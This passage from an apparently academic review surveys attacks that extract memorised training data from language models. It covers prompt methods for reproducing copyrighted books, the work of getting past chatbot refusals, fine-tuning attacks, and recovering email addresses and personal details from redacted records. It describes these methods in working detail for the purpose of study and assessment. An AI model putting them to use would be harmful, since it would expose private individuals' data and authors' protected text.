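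|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

A book's presence in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a model has memorised. The amount also depends on the developer's choices and on the book's popularity, probably because popular books have copies and excerpts across the web. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, one of the books drawn at random, coverage was about 49 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B and between 4 and 6 per cent for DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions generally memorised more than older ones.

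A model that reproduces a passage from a book may have learned it from another source. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and lines from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

Because these books are published, an outsider could realistically use the true prefix as a prompt. If the weights are public, an author can run the same test as the model's developer to check whether the model contains their book. Extraction is a poor way to pirate a book, though. Cooper and colleagues concede that a pirate would need at least half the text to use as prompts, and might have to make 1,000 attempts at each passage with no way to tell which output was right.

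A pirate would need to start from a few words, as researchers did when they extracted *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. They prompted the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the book's first line, and had it generate 50 tokens at a time using beam search. Their program added each piece to the prompt and dropped the oldest piece once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens. From then on, the prompt contained only the model's own output. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers inserted the next heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE", which requires no copy of the book. This produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers call it an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests that also began with a short opening phrase and extracted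 text from commercial chatbots, though not in every case.

### Is the true prefix an upper limit?

The measured rate would be an upper bound on the real risk if the tester already had the best possible prompt. But without using training data, Nasr and colleagues obtained 618 sequences that true prefixes had missed, which is evidence against that assumption. Later work has found other ways to extract more than the standard test does, but most require at least as much knowledge of the training data.

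Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024), in *Alpaca against Vicuna*, had one language model write prompts for another. Their victims were mostly instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Such a model may treat an unfinished passage as something to discuss or refuse, so a plain prefix can be a bad way to test it. In the main version of the attack, GPT-4 turns a training passage into an instruction. A smaller model, Zephyr 7B, rewrites this instruction in 24 ways, the program keeps the best version, and the cycle runs three times. The score for a prompt p is

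α × overlap(output, true suffix) − (1 − α) × overlap(p, true suffix)

The second term penalises prompts that contain the answer. Overlap here means the ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with or without gaps.

The optimised prompts usually produced more overlap than the true prefixes. For book passages and Tulu, an instruction-tuned version of Llama, the average overlap rose from 0.172 to 0.233. For web pages and Vicuna, another such version, it rose only from 0.205 to 0.213. On a model from which other researchers had tried to remove *Harry Potter*, the overlap was 23.6 per cent with optimised prompts and 10.2 per cent with true prefixes.

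These results are weak evidence about what an outsider could extract. The method uses the true suffix to write the first instruction and to select the best rewrite, so the simulated attacker already has the text it is trying to extract. The penalty removes shared wording, but a prompt can still describe the passage's contents in other words. Kassem and colleagues found that starting from the prefix alone worked about as well. They also trained a classifier to replace the suffix in the scoring, but they trained it on prompts optimised with full training passages. Its F1 score of 70 per cent, which combines precision and recall, measures how well it distinguished successful prompts from unsuccessful ones and is not an extraction rate. They acknowledge that their method is mainly for auditing and requires access to some of the training data.

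An overlap of 0.2 is also far from a verbatim copy. When Kassem and colleagues ran the attack on books that were not in the training data, it still scored 16.7, against 23.3 for books that were, so more than two thirds of the score was attainable without memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues report a similar problem with a different method that searches for a short prompt to make the model output a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, this worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Optimised prompts therefore need a control on comparable unseen text even more than plain prefixes do.

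More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, have stronger evidence, because they required an exact match of 50 tokens. They argue that a real attacker would not stop after one prompt and one model. Using 100,000 random sequences from the training data of the Pythia models, they counted a suffix as extracted if any combination of prompt and model produced it. Their variations included:

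- **Prompt length.** Longer prefixes recovered more in total, but some suffixes came out only after a shorter one.
- **Noise.** Random characters placed before the prefix brought out a few new suffixes. Deleting or masking words inside the prefix sharply reduced the rate.
- **Model size.** Smaller models sometimes reproduced text that larger ones did not.
- **Checkpoints.** These are copies of a model saved during training. Combining several raised the rate by more than half over any single one.

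Together, such variations roughly doubled the extraction rate. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the rates but did not change this pattern.

Despite the paper's title, the attacker still needs the training prefixes. The formal definition splits a training example into prefix and suffix, then applies every variation to that true prefix. More and colleagues point out that someone who already has 500 tokens of a record can shorten or alter them without learning anything new. That is correct, but it doesn't explain how the attacker got the 500 tokens. Because extraction is sensitive to missing words, an attacker who remembers a passage imperfectly would do much worse. The researchers also check hits against the true text, and note that a real attacker would have to spend resources on both the extra queries and the verification. Assuming access to checkpoints is more realistic,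 because companies do release successive versions of their models, although these are not usually snapshots of a single training run.

The same applies to their test on personal identifiers. They took 2,000 passages from the Pile, cut each one off just before an identifier, and looked for the identifier in the next 100 tokens the model generated. The best single model produced 22.16 per cent of the identifiers, and several checkpoints together produced 33.07 per cent. The attacker in this test has the exact text before each identifier, and every additional checkpoint gives another chance to guess it.

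Text placed before the prefix can also change the result. Many deployed systems put retrieved documents in front of a user's words. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, simulated this with 50,000 randomly chosen web passages and three instruction-tuned models. Adding a document, relevant or not, moved some suffixes above their threshold but more below it. The added text made less difference when the prefix was longer. The practical effect may be small. Most of the suffixes that changed status were close to the threshold, which corresponds to a probability of about one in nine million for a 32-token suffix, so hardly any attacker would sample often enough to see them.

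The standard test therefore does not set an upper limit on what an attacker with the same prefix can extract. It may still greatly overstate what an outsider with none of the record could extract.

### Prompts that surround the gap

All these prompts come before the text they are meant to recover, because most language models generate from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start with a text in which some or all tokens are blank and fill in the blanks over several rounds, using the words on both sides. A tester can therefore hide any part of a training record and supply the rest as the prompt.

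Tests that used only prefixes made diffusion language models look comparatively safe. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that conventional models leaked more than diffusion models when given the text before a personal identifier. It also proved that, under an assumption about how the model recovers tokens, filling the blanks in smaller steps makes an exact copy more likely. The decoding settings, as well as the prompt, can therefore affect a test's result.

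*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* tests how the position of the known text affects extraction from two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 passages from the Pile. The models saw 50 of every 100 tokens. LLaDA filled in the rest exactly for 0.18 per cent of passages when it saw the first half, and for 0.41 per cent when it saw 25 tokens at each end. When the 50 tokens were scattered at random, it recovered 56 per cent of the missing tokens, because short gaps are often easy to fill without having seen the text, but only 0.37 per cent of whole passages.

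The gain was much larger for personal identifiers. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Enron emails and blanked out only the email address or phone number. LLaDA recovered 40.5 per cent of the addresses this way, compared with 16.3 per cent from the preceding text alone. It had recovered 1.4 per cent before fine-tuning.

Anyone with a redacted copy of the message could write this prompt, for example after a court had ordered the company to release one. But the experiment gives this attacker two advantages. First, it hides only one kind of identifier, while a careful redactor would also remove the names, from which many work addresses can be guessed. Second, the number of blanks equals the number of tokens in the missing address. An attacker might be able to estimate that number from the length of a black bar, but not from a "[removed]" label. They could try several lengths, but would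 get more wrong answers.

The researchers take the rise from 1.4 to 40.5 per cent as confirmation that the model had memorised these addresses. But the base model is an imperfect control, because fine-tuning on Enron emails also teaches a model the usual format of Enron addresses, which can help it guess even addresses it never saw. The model may therefore have guessed some of the 40.5 per cent rather than memorised them.

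An attacker with a redacted copy can use a conventional model instead of a diffusion model, even though conventional models can't fill a gap directly. The attacker samples 16 candidates from the text before the gap, appends the text that follows to each, and keeps the candidate that makes the whole passage most probable. Llama 2 7B recovered about 50 per cent of the Enron addresses this way, compared with 35.9 per cent from the preceding text alone. LLaDA, a diffusion model, recovered 40.5 per cent by filling the gap directly.

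Diffusion models do allow one attack that recovers a request from its answer. The researchers fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on pairs of user requests and answers, then supplied only the answer. LLaDA reconstructed the exact request in 3.36 per cent of cases and Dream in 1.78 per cent. Someone who had seen a published answer could write this prompt without knowing anything about the request. The attack would work only if the developer had trained the model on that conversation, so it exposes past users whose chats became training data, not the model's current users.

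## Attacks made without the training data

Prompting a model with a true prefix tests what an attacker who already has part of a record can extract. To test what an attacker with none of the record can extract, the tester has to write prompts without the training data and use that data only afterwards to check the output.

### GPT-2 in 2020

Carlini and colleagues had to attack GPT-2 without its training data, because OpenAI had not released the data, which consisted of web pages linked from Reddit. They generated three sets of 200,000 texts, each text 256 tokens long. For the first set, they gave the model only a start-of-text marker, which produced many duplicates, including several hundred copies of one streaming site's user guidelines. For the second, they made the selection of the first 20 tokens more random to vary how the texts began. For the third, they started each text with 5 to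 10 tokens from web pages they had collected themselves.

The researchers could not check 600,000 texts by hand, so they ranked them. Ranking by the probability GPT-2 gave each text worked badly. Of 100 texts picked from the 1,000 highest-ranked in the first set, only 9 were memorised, because the model also gives a high probability to junk such as "I love you" repeated many times. Other measures compared GPT-2's probability with that of a smaller model, or with the size of the text after compression by the program zlib. Repetitive text compresses to almost nothing, so a text that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib cannot shrink much is more likely to be memorised. With zlib, the number of memorised texts rose from 9 to 59 in the first set and was 67 in the third.

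The three sets and six ranking measures made 18 combinations, and 100 texts from each gave 1,800 candidates. Web searches and OpenAI's check confirmed 604 distinct memorised texts, or 33.5 per cent of the candidates. Most were news, log files, licences and similar public text, but 16 contained private individuals' contact details, which the researchers masked in print.

The researchers did not have the training set, so they could have used it by accident only if some of the web pages they used for the third set were also in it. They reduced this risk by collecting the pages from a different source, and they put at most ten tokens of any page into a prompt. Anyone else could have downloaded the same pages, so an overlap would not have given the simulated attacker an unrealistic advantage.

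### Checking by machine

By 2023, the attack on GPT-2 had verifiably recovered about 0.00001 per cent of the model's training set, whereas tests that used true prefixes from the training data had recovered roughly 1 per cent of that data in many models. Either prompts written without the training data were far weaker, or they had already produced a lot of training text that nobody had been able to verify. Nasr and colleagues found that the second explanation was mostly right.

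The attackers downloaded 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, drew hundreds of millions of five-token snippets from it and used each one as a prompt. Wikipedia was in the training data of the first models they tested, so these prompts were not strictly free of training data. But anyone can copy five tokens from Wikipedia, and such a short snippet reveals very little about the text that follows it.

To check the output, they built a suffix array for each training set. This is an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, which lets a program look up any string quickly. The researchers counted an output as a hit if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared verbatim in the training set. They chose this length after comparing news articles with older training data. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that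 figure to be safe.

Researchers generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models. Between 0.16 and 1.44 per cent of each model's tokens belonged to copied sequences, and the number of distinct copied 50-token sequences ranged from about 365,000 for GPT-Neo 1.3B to 2.9 million for RedPajama 7B. These sequences overlap, and one copied passage of 256 tokens contains 207 of them, so the counts are not directly comparable with the 604 texts from GPT-2.

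The number of queries also affected which model looked safer. Pythia 1.4B at first produced more distinct training text than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but it began to repeat itself sooner, and GPT-Neo overtook it after enough queries. With 500 times as much output, GPT-Neo 6B produced more than 30 million distinct sequences.

For models whose training data is secret, the researchers compared the output with a substitute, nine terabytes of text combined from four public training collections. They assumed that a model was very unlikely to reproduce 50 tokens of this text by coincidence. This check misses any training text that is not in the substitute, but the researchers still found copied text in all nine models they tested. It made up between 0.031 per cent of tokens, for OPT 1.3B, and 0.852 per cent, for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI offers only as an online service.

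### ChatGPT

At first, ChatGPT looked safer than any of these models. When Nasr and colleagues asked it to continue random snippets, only 0.02 per cent of the 50 million tokens it generated matched the substitute data. OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, so it tended to reply to a snippet instead of continuing it.

The researchers then found an unusual kind of request that made the model stop writing conversationally and produce text resembling web pages, some of it copied from training data. The request required no knowledge of that data, but it gave the attacker little control over whose data came out. For $200, the researchers obtained more than 10,000 distinct training passages, the longest of them over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9 per cent contained personal identifiers that also appeared in the substitute data. They reported the problem to OpenAI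 and waited 90 days before publishing. The same request did not work on the other production models they tested.

These counts are too low because the substitute was incomplete. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 of them, while the automatic check had found only 70.

### An empty email header

A prompt can resemble the start of a record without containing anything from one. In May 2026, Makhlouf and colleagues reported sending 5,000 prompts to GPT-J-6B, which Nasr and colleagues call GPT-Neo 6B. Each prompt was an email header with every field left blank. Across three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 distinct Enron addresses from the training data per run.

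The researchers repeated the test with prompts copied from the first twelve words of real training emails. These are the average numbers of distinct real values per run:

| Model | Email addresses, blank header | Email addresses, real text | Phone numbers, blank header | Phone numbers, real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 88 | 75 | 45 | 35 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 172 | 163 | 58 | 58 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 263 | 184 | 90 | 74 |
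| GPT-J-6B | 374 | 413 | 76 | 180 |

Knowing real training text gave the attacker little or no advantage in extracting email addresses, since the gap between 374 and 413 is within the variation between runs. It clearly helped only with phone numbers from GPT-J-6B. The form of the prompt mattered more. Targeted sentences such as "please send an email to" drew only 114 real addresses from GPT-J-6B, probably because a blank header looks more like the emails in the training data.

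This result is consistent with the finding that longer true prefixes extract more. Twelve words is a short prefix, and the test counted any Enron address in the reply, even if it came from a different email than the prompt. An attacker looking for one particular person's address would have gained much less from a blank header. The 374 addresses are only about 0.4 per cent of the 86,689 that the researchers could check against.

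### Which outputs are real?

An average blank-header run on GPT-J-6B produced 4,963 different strings that looked like email addresses. Of these, 374 were verified, or about one in 13, and an attacker could not tell from the list which ones they were. An attacker would do even worse with smaller models, since only 263 of 6,382 strings from Pythia 1.4B were real, and 1 of 379 from Pythia 70M.

An attacker can search the web for public text, as the testers did. Searching doesn't help with text that was never online, such as a patient's message, where a leak would do the most harm. For such text, the attacker has to rely on signs in the output itself.

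Nasr and colleagues tested whether the comparison with zlib that had worked on GPT-2 could also identify memorised text in ChatGPT's output. At the strictest setting they report, a manual search found just over 30 per cent of the selected outputs on the web. They call this a high-precision attack, but an attacker relying on it would still have misjudged about two outputs in three.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, from December 2025, compares 11 methods of ranking candidate suffixes. Most of them come from membership inference, the task of determining whether a given text was in a model's training data. The researchers gave GPT-Neo 1.3B 1,000 true prefixes of 50 tokens, generated 20 possible suffixes for each and used every method to pick one. Choosing the suffix to which the model gave the highest probability was right 50.8 per cent of the time,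 and the best method reached 51.0 per cent.

The researchers expect more false answers in practice, because this attacker still starts with a true prefix and the targets come from the LM-Extraction benchmark of easily extracted text.

The methods differed more in the separate task of deciding whether the chosen suffix was right. The model's own probability scored a random right suffix higher than a random wrong one 82.6 per cent of the time. The best method, which compares how probable the suffix is with and without the prefix, did so 87.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers set this method to accept 5 per cent of the wrong suffixes, it accepted about 41 per cent of the right ones.

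The usefulness of such a filter depends on how many answers are right to begin with. In this test about half were, so nearly nine in ten of the accepted answers would be right. If only one answer in 100 were right and the filter worked equally well, it would accept 41 right answers and 495 wrong ones out of 10,000. A filter that combined several methods did somewhat better, but the researchers had to train it on answers already labelled right or wrong, which attackers usually lack.

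These methods also require token probabilities, which many chatbots do not reveal. Mao and colleagues attacked the DNA model Evo 2 without them, by looking for agreement among up to 30 continuations of each prompt. Some of their matches with the training data ran to 5,000 bases, the full length of the output. Requiring more continuations to agree raised the share of genuine matches but lost some of them. Agreement is an imperfect sign, because continuations can also agree where genomes contain repetitive stretches or sequences shared by related organisms. Ranking by probability instead mainly selected repetitive sequences, a problem Carlini and colleagues also had with GPT-2.

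### What attacks on commercial chatbots had to supply

Recognising a hit is much easier when the target is a published book, since the attacker can buy a copy. *Extracting books from production language models* describes attacks on four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied the first sentence or two of a book and an instruction to continue it word for word. If the model began correctly, they kept asking it to go on, without giving it any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to get around the models' refusals. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows:

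| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the requests to continue | Had to get around an initial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The score counts only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The companies keep their training data secret, so the claim that the models had memorised this text depends on the length of the matches. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and none of the four models could continue even its opening.

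The researchers recovered almost all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them still in copyright. They had mostly chosen books that an open model was known to have memorised, yet most attempts recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. They used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by safety.

The reference copies also influenced the attack. For each model, the researchers tried several settings, such as the length of each reply, and kept those that recovered the most text. For Gemini, they chose the settings by comparing outputs with the true text of *Harry Potter*. This comparison requires a copy of the text, so the reported figures are realistic for testing a known book but probably too high for recovering an unknown text.

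An attacker can also change the model before prompting it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of books not used in the fine-tuning. The models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some of these books, with single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, which they must have memorised earlier. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect.

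These percentages come from a generous measure, which pools 100 outputs for each excerpt and counts any run of five or more words that matches the book. In the tests on other authors, the models covered about 49 per cent of a book on average, but more than three quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored 7.4 per cent on average and never copied more than 26 words in a row. The evidence of copying is much stronger for some books. For example, the fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced nearly 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more.

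The attack requires access to fine-tuning, which companies sell, and a summary of each 300-to-500-word excerpt. Liu and colleagues had another model write the summaries from the books, and the summaries often included exact phrases, although the researchers describe their prompts as containing no text from the books. They excluded those phrases from the score but left them in the prompts. A reader working from memory would write vaguer summaries, which might extract less. An outsider attacking a medical record this way would have to know what each part was about.

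### When an attack finds nothing

Nasr and colleagues showed that a failed attack is weak evidence that a model has not memorised a text. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, which they therefore knew it had memorised, and prompted the model with everything except the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5 per cent of them exactly. The related model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which has less conversational training, completed 75 per cent of the same passages. A tester who relied on the first result would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorised almost none of this text.

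Small changes to a prompt can affect extraction as much as conversational training does. When Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with "3.14159", greedy decoding gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly. With "pi is 3.14159", it gave the first 799. They also retested 273 memorised texts that they had found by prompting the model with short snippets from the web. GPT-2 reproduced none of them reliably from the same snippet, but it reliably reproduced nearly all of them when given everything that preceded the memorised part.

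A refusal is also weak evidence of safety. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so the attack recovered only 4 per cent of the book. The researchers then prompted the model with the first sentence of each chapter and repeated requests it had refused. This recovered more text, but they had to supply more of the book. Liu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 405B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The earlier version readily reproduced books, while the later one reproduced little more than would be expected by chance. After the researchers fine-tuned the later version, it reproduced most of the text again.

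Even an attack that combines several prompts and versions of a model, like that of More and colleagues, covers only the prompts that somebody thought to try, so Nasr and colleagues tried to estimate how much text their attack had not reached. They used the Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance that the next item will be new from how often earlier items have recurred. It cannot be used when an attack finds nothing, because there are no repetitions to count. ChatGPT had produced over 93 per cent of its memorised strings only once, a sign that many more remained. The method gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, which the researchers considered far too low because the same method had needed much more data to give a stable answer for GPT-Neo 6B. They compared the two models' rates and put the likely total in the hundreds of millions.

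## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows about a person

Many real attackers want a particular person's details and already know something about that person, such as a name, an illness or the contents of a redacted file. Some experiments vary this knowledge to find out how much more information the model leaks as a result.

### The exact context or only a name

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, compared an attacker who has the exact text before an email address with one who knows only the owner's name. They took 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails in GPT-Neo's training data. They left out addresses at Enron itself, because the model could have worked those out from the names. The largest model they tested, with 2.7 billion parameters, gave these results:

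| What the prompt contained | Correct addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address | 285 | 8.80% |
| The 50 tokens before the address | 177 | 5.47% |
| The name, in "the email address of … is" | 1 | 0.03% |
| The name, in the header of a quoted email | 40 | 1.24% |

The researchers conclude that the model has memorised many addresses but rarely connects them with their owners. Larger models may do somewhat better. In *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a model with 20 billion parameters correctly predicted about 3 per cent of email addresses and 1 per cent of phone numbers.

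An attacker may also know where the person works, and therefore the domain of their email address (the part after the @ sign). With the domain, the success rate of the 2.7-billion-parameter model rose to 11.77 per cent. But a simple rule that combined the person's name with the domain, without any model, was right 15.75 per cent of the time. The model's higher success rate is therefore not evidence that it leaked more, because knowing the domain made the addresses easier to guess.

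Huang and colleagues doubt that the exact context would help a real attacker, because an outsider can't get it if the training data is private, and anyone who finds it in public data can read the address that follows. Later researchers still use this test to represent a well-informed attacker. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) test a defence with contexts of 50, 100 and 200 tokens and treat the longer ones as greater knowledge of the training material. But context length measures how much of the document the attacker has, which can be quite different from how much they know about the person.

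### Checking for one's own data

People know many of their own details and can use them to test a model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *ProPILE*, built a tool for this purpose. The user enters several personal details, leaves one out, and checks how likely the model is to supply it. Someone might give their name, employer and email address, for example, and look for their phone number. The researchers say that the model links the missing detail *a* to the person if

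P(*a* | the person's other details) > P(*a*)

This condition is easy to meet without any leak, since a name alone makes an email address containing that name more likely.

The user can write the prompt using only what they already know, and can recognise a correct answer. A former partner or a company that has bought customer records might know enough to write the same prompt, but would still have to check the answer.

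Kim and colleagues tried the tool on OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, and report that suitable prompts can make it disclose many types of detail. But Zhou, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting the Shadows*, describe the success rate of this approach as low and say that true training prefixes work much better. Kim and colleagues also offer a stronger version for companies that want to test their own models. It tunes a soft prompt on a few hundred training records, and they found that this increased leakage considerably. This version requires the model's weights, so a member of the public could not run it on a commercial model.

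### A redacted copy of the record

A redacted record gives the attacker the context but not the redacted information, so Huang and colleagues' objection does not apply to it. An outsider might obtain such a record through a court-ordered release. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* adds a partial leak as another possible source.

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues measured what such a copy adds. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails and online reviews of healthcare providers. Then they masked the identifiers in training sentences and tried to recover them. An older attack used only the text before a masked name. Their own attack also used the text after it, and filled any other gaps in the sentence with plausible words from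 a public model. In a third test, the attacker also had a list of candidates that included the right answer. The results for GPT-2 Large were as follows:

| What the attacker has | Court judgments | Enron emails | Healthcare reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the gap | 5.81% | 1.75% | 0.65% |
| Text on both sides | 18.27% | 12.68% | 1.69% |
| Text on both sides and 500 candidates | 51.03% | 34.14% | 15.55% |
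| Text on both sides and 100 candidates | 70.11% | 50.50% | 28.31% |

Part of the improvement from the first row to the second comes from the newer attack's method, which generates and compares 64 guesses instead of taking the first. The candidate list made a much larger difference. A random choice among 100 candidates would be right 1 per cent of the time. A real attacker might have a similar list, such as a staff directory, but the researchers took their candidates from the training data, so the attacker was choosing among identifiers the model had seen.

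In *R.R.* (short for "recollect and rank"), Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) made a stronger attack on redacted text. The attacker gives the model the whole redacted text and asks it to repeat the text with the gaps filled in. After 40 attempts, a program collects the names, dates and other details that the model supplied and ranks them by how well each fits the text. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the top-ranked detail was correct for 25.68 per cent of the gaps in court judgments and 33.31 per cent of those in Enron emails. The best earlier attacks' success rates were 13.51 and 19.14 per cent.

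These figures include details that are easy to guess. The researchers note that New York and Los Angeles appear often, and that a "date" in one of their datasets is usually just a year. Their attacker also knows which public model the company started from and uses it to adjust the ranking, but removing this adjustment lowered the success rate by about one percentage point at most.

Both attacks assume that the company redacted the copy it released but trained the model on the original. Meng and colleagues warn that "scrubbed training data is not safe", but the models they attacked were trained on the original data. When Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on redacted court judgments instead, the attack without a candidate list recovered 0 per cent of the identifiers. The attack with 100 candidates was right 1 per cent of the time, no better than chance. These rates may be slightly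 too low, because the researchers used the same software to redact the data and to find leaks, and it would have missed the same identifiers both times.

### Six levels of knowledge about the same people

These studies used different data, models and methods, so their results can't show which kind of knowledge helps most. Furukawa and Oprea tested six levels of knowledge on the same fine-tuned models.

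They started with medical and legal questions from Reddit, along with the replies. They used a language model to extend each exchange into a longer conversation in which the user needs help that involves personal details, such as finding a nearby hospital or writing to a lawyer. The details belonged to invented people whose age, sex and background matched the original post. Each person appeared in two or three conversations on average. The details had to appear in the assistant's replies, because this kind of fine-tuning trains the model only to produce those replies.

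Invented people suited this purpose better than the Enron emails, because a model may have seen the emails before fine-tuning, and a correct answer might come from that earlier training.

The attacker always knows the person's name and tries to recover their city, email address or date of birth. Most of the prompts state what else the attacker knows and end with an unfinished sentence. One prompt, for example, lists the symptoms of an invented patient and ends with "The date of birth of Todd Vasquez is". Two of the six work differently:

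- **Redacted record.** The prompt copies the assistant's reply up to the missing detail and removes or replaces the other identifiers. It is therefore close to a true prefix.
- **Dataset format.** The prompt keeps the subject area and layout of the replies but replaces the person's problem with a generic one, such as a headache or a dispute over wages.

### How the attack finds and ranks its guesses

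Ordinary decoding can discard a correct answer too early. A model might assign "12/1" a higher probability than "12/3" as the start of a date, yet assign the complete date "12/31" a higher probability than "12/11". Furukawa and Oprea's method, COVA, lets the pool of unfinished guesses grow to 500 before cutting it to 300, so more of them can be completed.

The attacker then has to deal with answers that are likely for anyone. A model may rank Chicago highly for every patient simply because Chicago is a large city. COVA therefore compares two prompts, one about the target and one that names only the type of detail, such as "The date of birth is". For a candidate answer C, the score is

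score(C) = log P(C | targeted prompt) − log P(C | generic prompt)

Suppose the model gives Chicago a probability of 0.04 with the targeted prompt and 0.05 with the generic one. For Gainesville, the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.0002. Chicago is still the more likely answer, but Gainesville has the higher score (2.30, compared with −0.22 for Chicago) because the person's name made it ten times more likely. Both probabilities come from the fine-tuned model, so the attacker doesn't need the base model.

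Furukawa and Oprea apply this score only to the top 10 cities and the top 20 dates of birth. They don't use it for email addresses, because a prompt without a name gives little information about which addresses are likely. The score can therefore change which answers are in the first five but not which are in the first 50, so any advantage COVA has in the 50-guess results comes from its wider search.

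With only the name, COVA found the right city within 50 guesses for 15.74 per cent of the patients, compared with 6.85 per cent for beam search and 8.60 per cent for repeated sampling from the 40 most likely tokens. Beam search reached 16.50 per cent when the attacker had the redacted record, so a skilled attacker using COVA with only a name did about as well as a less skilled one using beam search with most of the record.

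### What each kind of knowledge added

The next table shows the share of correct answers within 50 guesses (Recall@50) for the medical data and Qwen2.5 7B. The figures before fine-tuning come from the base model:

| Known besides the name | Who might know it | City, before fine-tuning | City, after | Date of birth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted record | Someone with a redacted copy who knows whose it is | 8.03% | 22.63% | 2.56% |
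| Dataset format | A user of the chatbot, or a clinic with similar records | 7.58% | 22.30% | 0.19% |
| Summary of symptoms | A close relative | 12.06% | 20.00% | 0.44% |
| A few keywords | A colleague | 12.22% | 19.79% | 0.35% |
| Age, sex, build and similar facts | A neighbour | 12.39% | 20.85% | 1.46% |
| Nothing | Anyone who has come across the name | 11.08% | 15.74% | 0.19% |

For email addresses, the rate after fine-tuning was 15.85 per cent when the attacker knew only the person's name and about 21 per cent with each of the five other kinds of knowledge. Knowing more than the name therefore helped, but the kind of extra knowledge made little difference. A handful of keywords was about as useful as a two-sentence summary or the redacted record.

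The low success rates for extracting dates of birth are even less impressive when the attacker knows the patient's age. Someone who also knew when the age was recorded could narrow the date of birth to about 365 possibilities. Fifty random guesses would then succeed about 14 per cent of the time, whereas the fine-tuned model succeeded for only 1.46 per cent of patients when the prompt gave their age.

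The attackers in the middle rows are less realistic than they look, because Furukawa and Oprea took the summaries and keywords from the training records, although the prompts contain no sentence from those records. Todd Vasquez's keywords include "blood in stool", whereas a colleague might know only that he had been off work with stomach trouble.

In the legal data, cities were easier to guess. Given only a person's name, the model found about 30 per cent of them before fine-tuning and about 36 per cent after. A tester who reported the full 36 per cent as leakage would have been counting mostly guesses.

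Furukawa and Oprea subtract the base model's success rate, whereas Lukas and colleagues exclude every identifier that the base model can already produce. Exclusion can hide real leaks, for example if a private person has the same name as a film star. Subtraction keeps those cases, but it is misleading if the base model fails for an unrelated reason. When Furukawa and Oprea repeated the test with a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions, fine-tuning seemed to have an unusually large effect on cities in the name-only setting, because the version without the records had sometimes produced too few valid city names, which made its success rate too low. Neither method separates memorised details from better guessing that the model learned during fine-tuning.

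The amount of leakage also depends on the model. With summaries of the medical records, fine-tuning raised the share of email addresses found within five guesses by 13.84 percentage points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and by 4.78 points for the 7-billion-parameter version. It lowered the share by 0.61 points for the 3-billion-parameter version.

### Knowing the format

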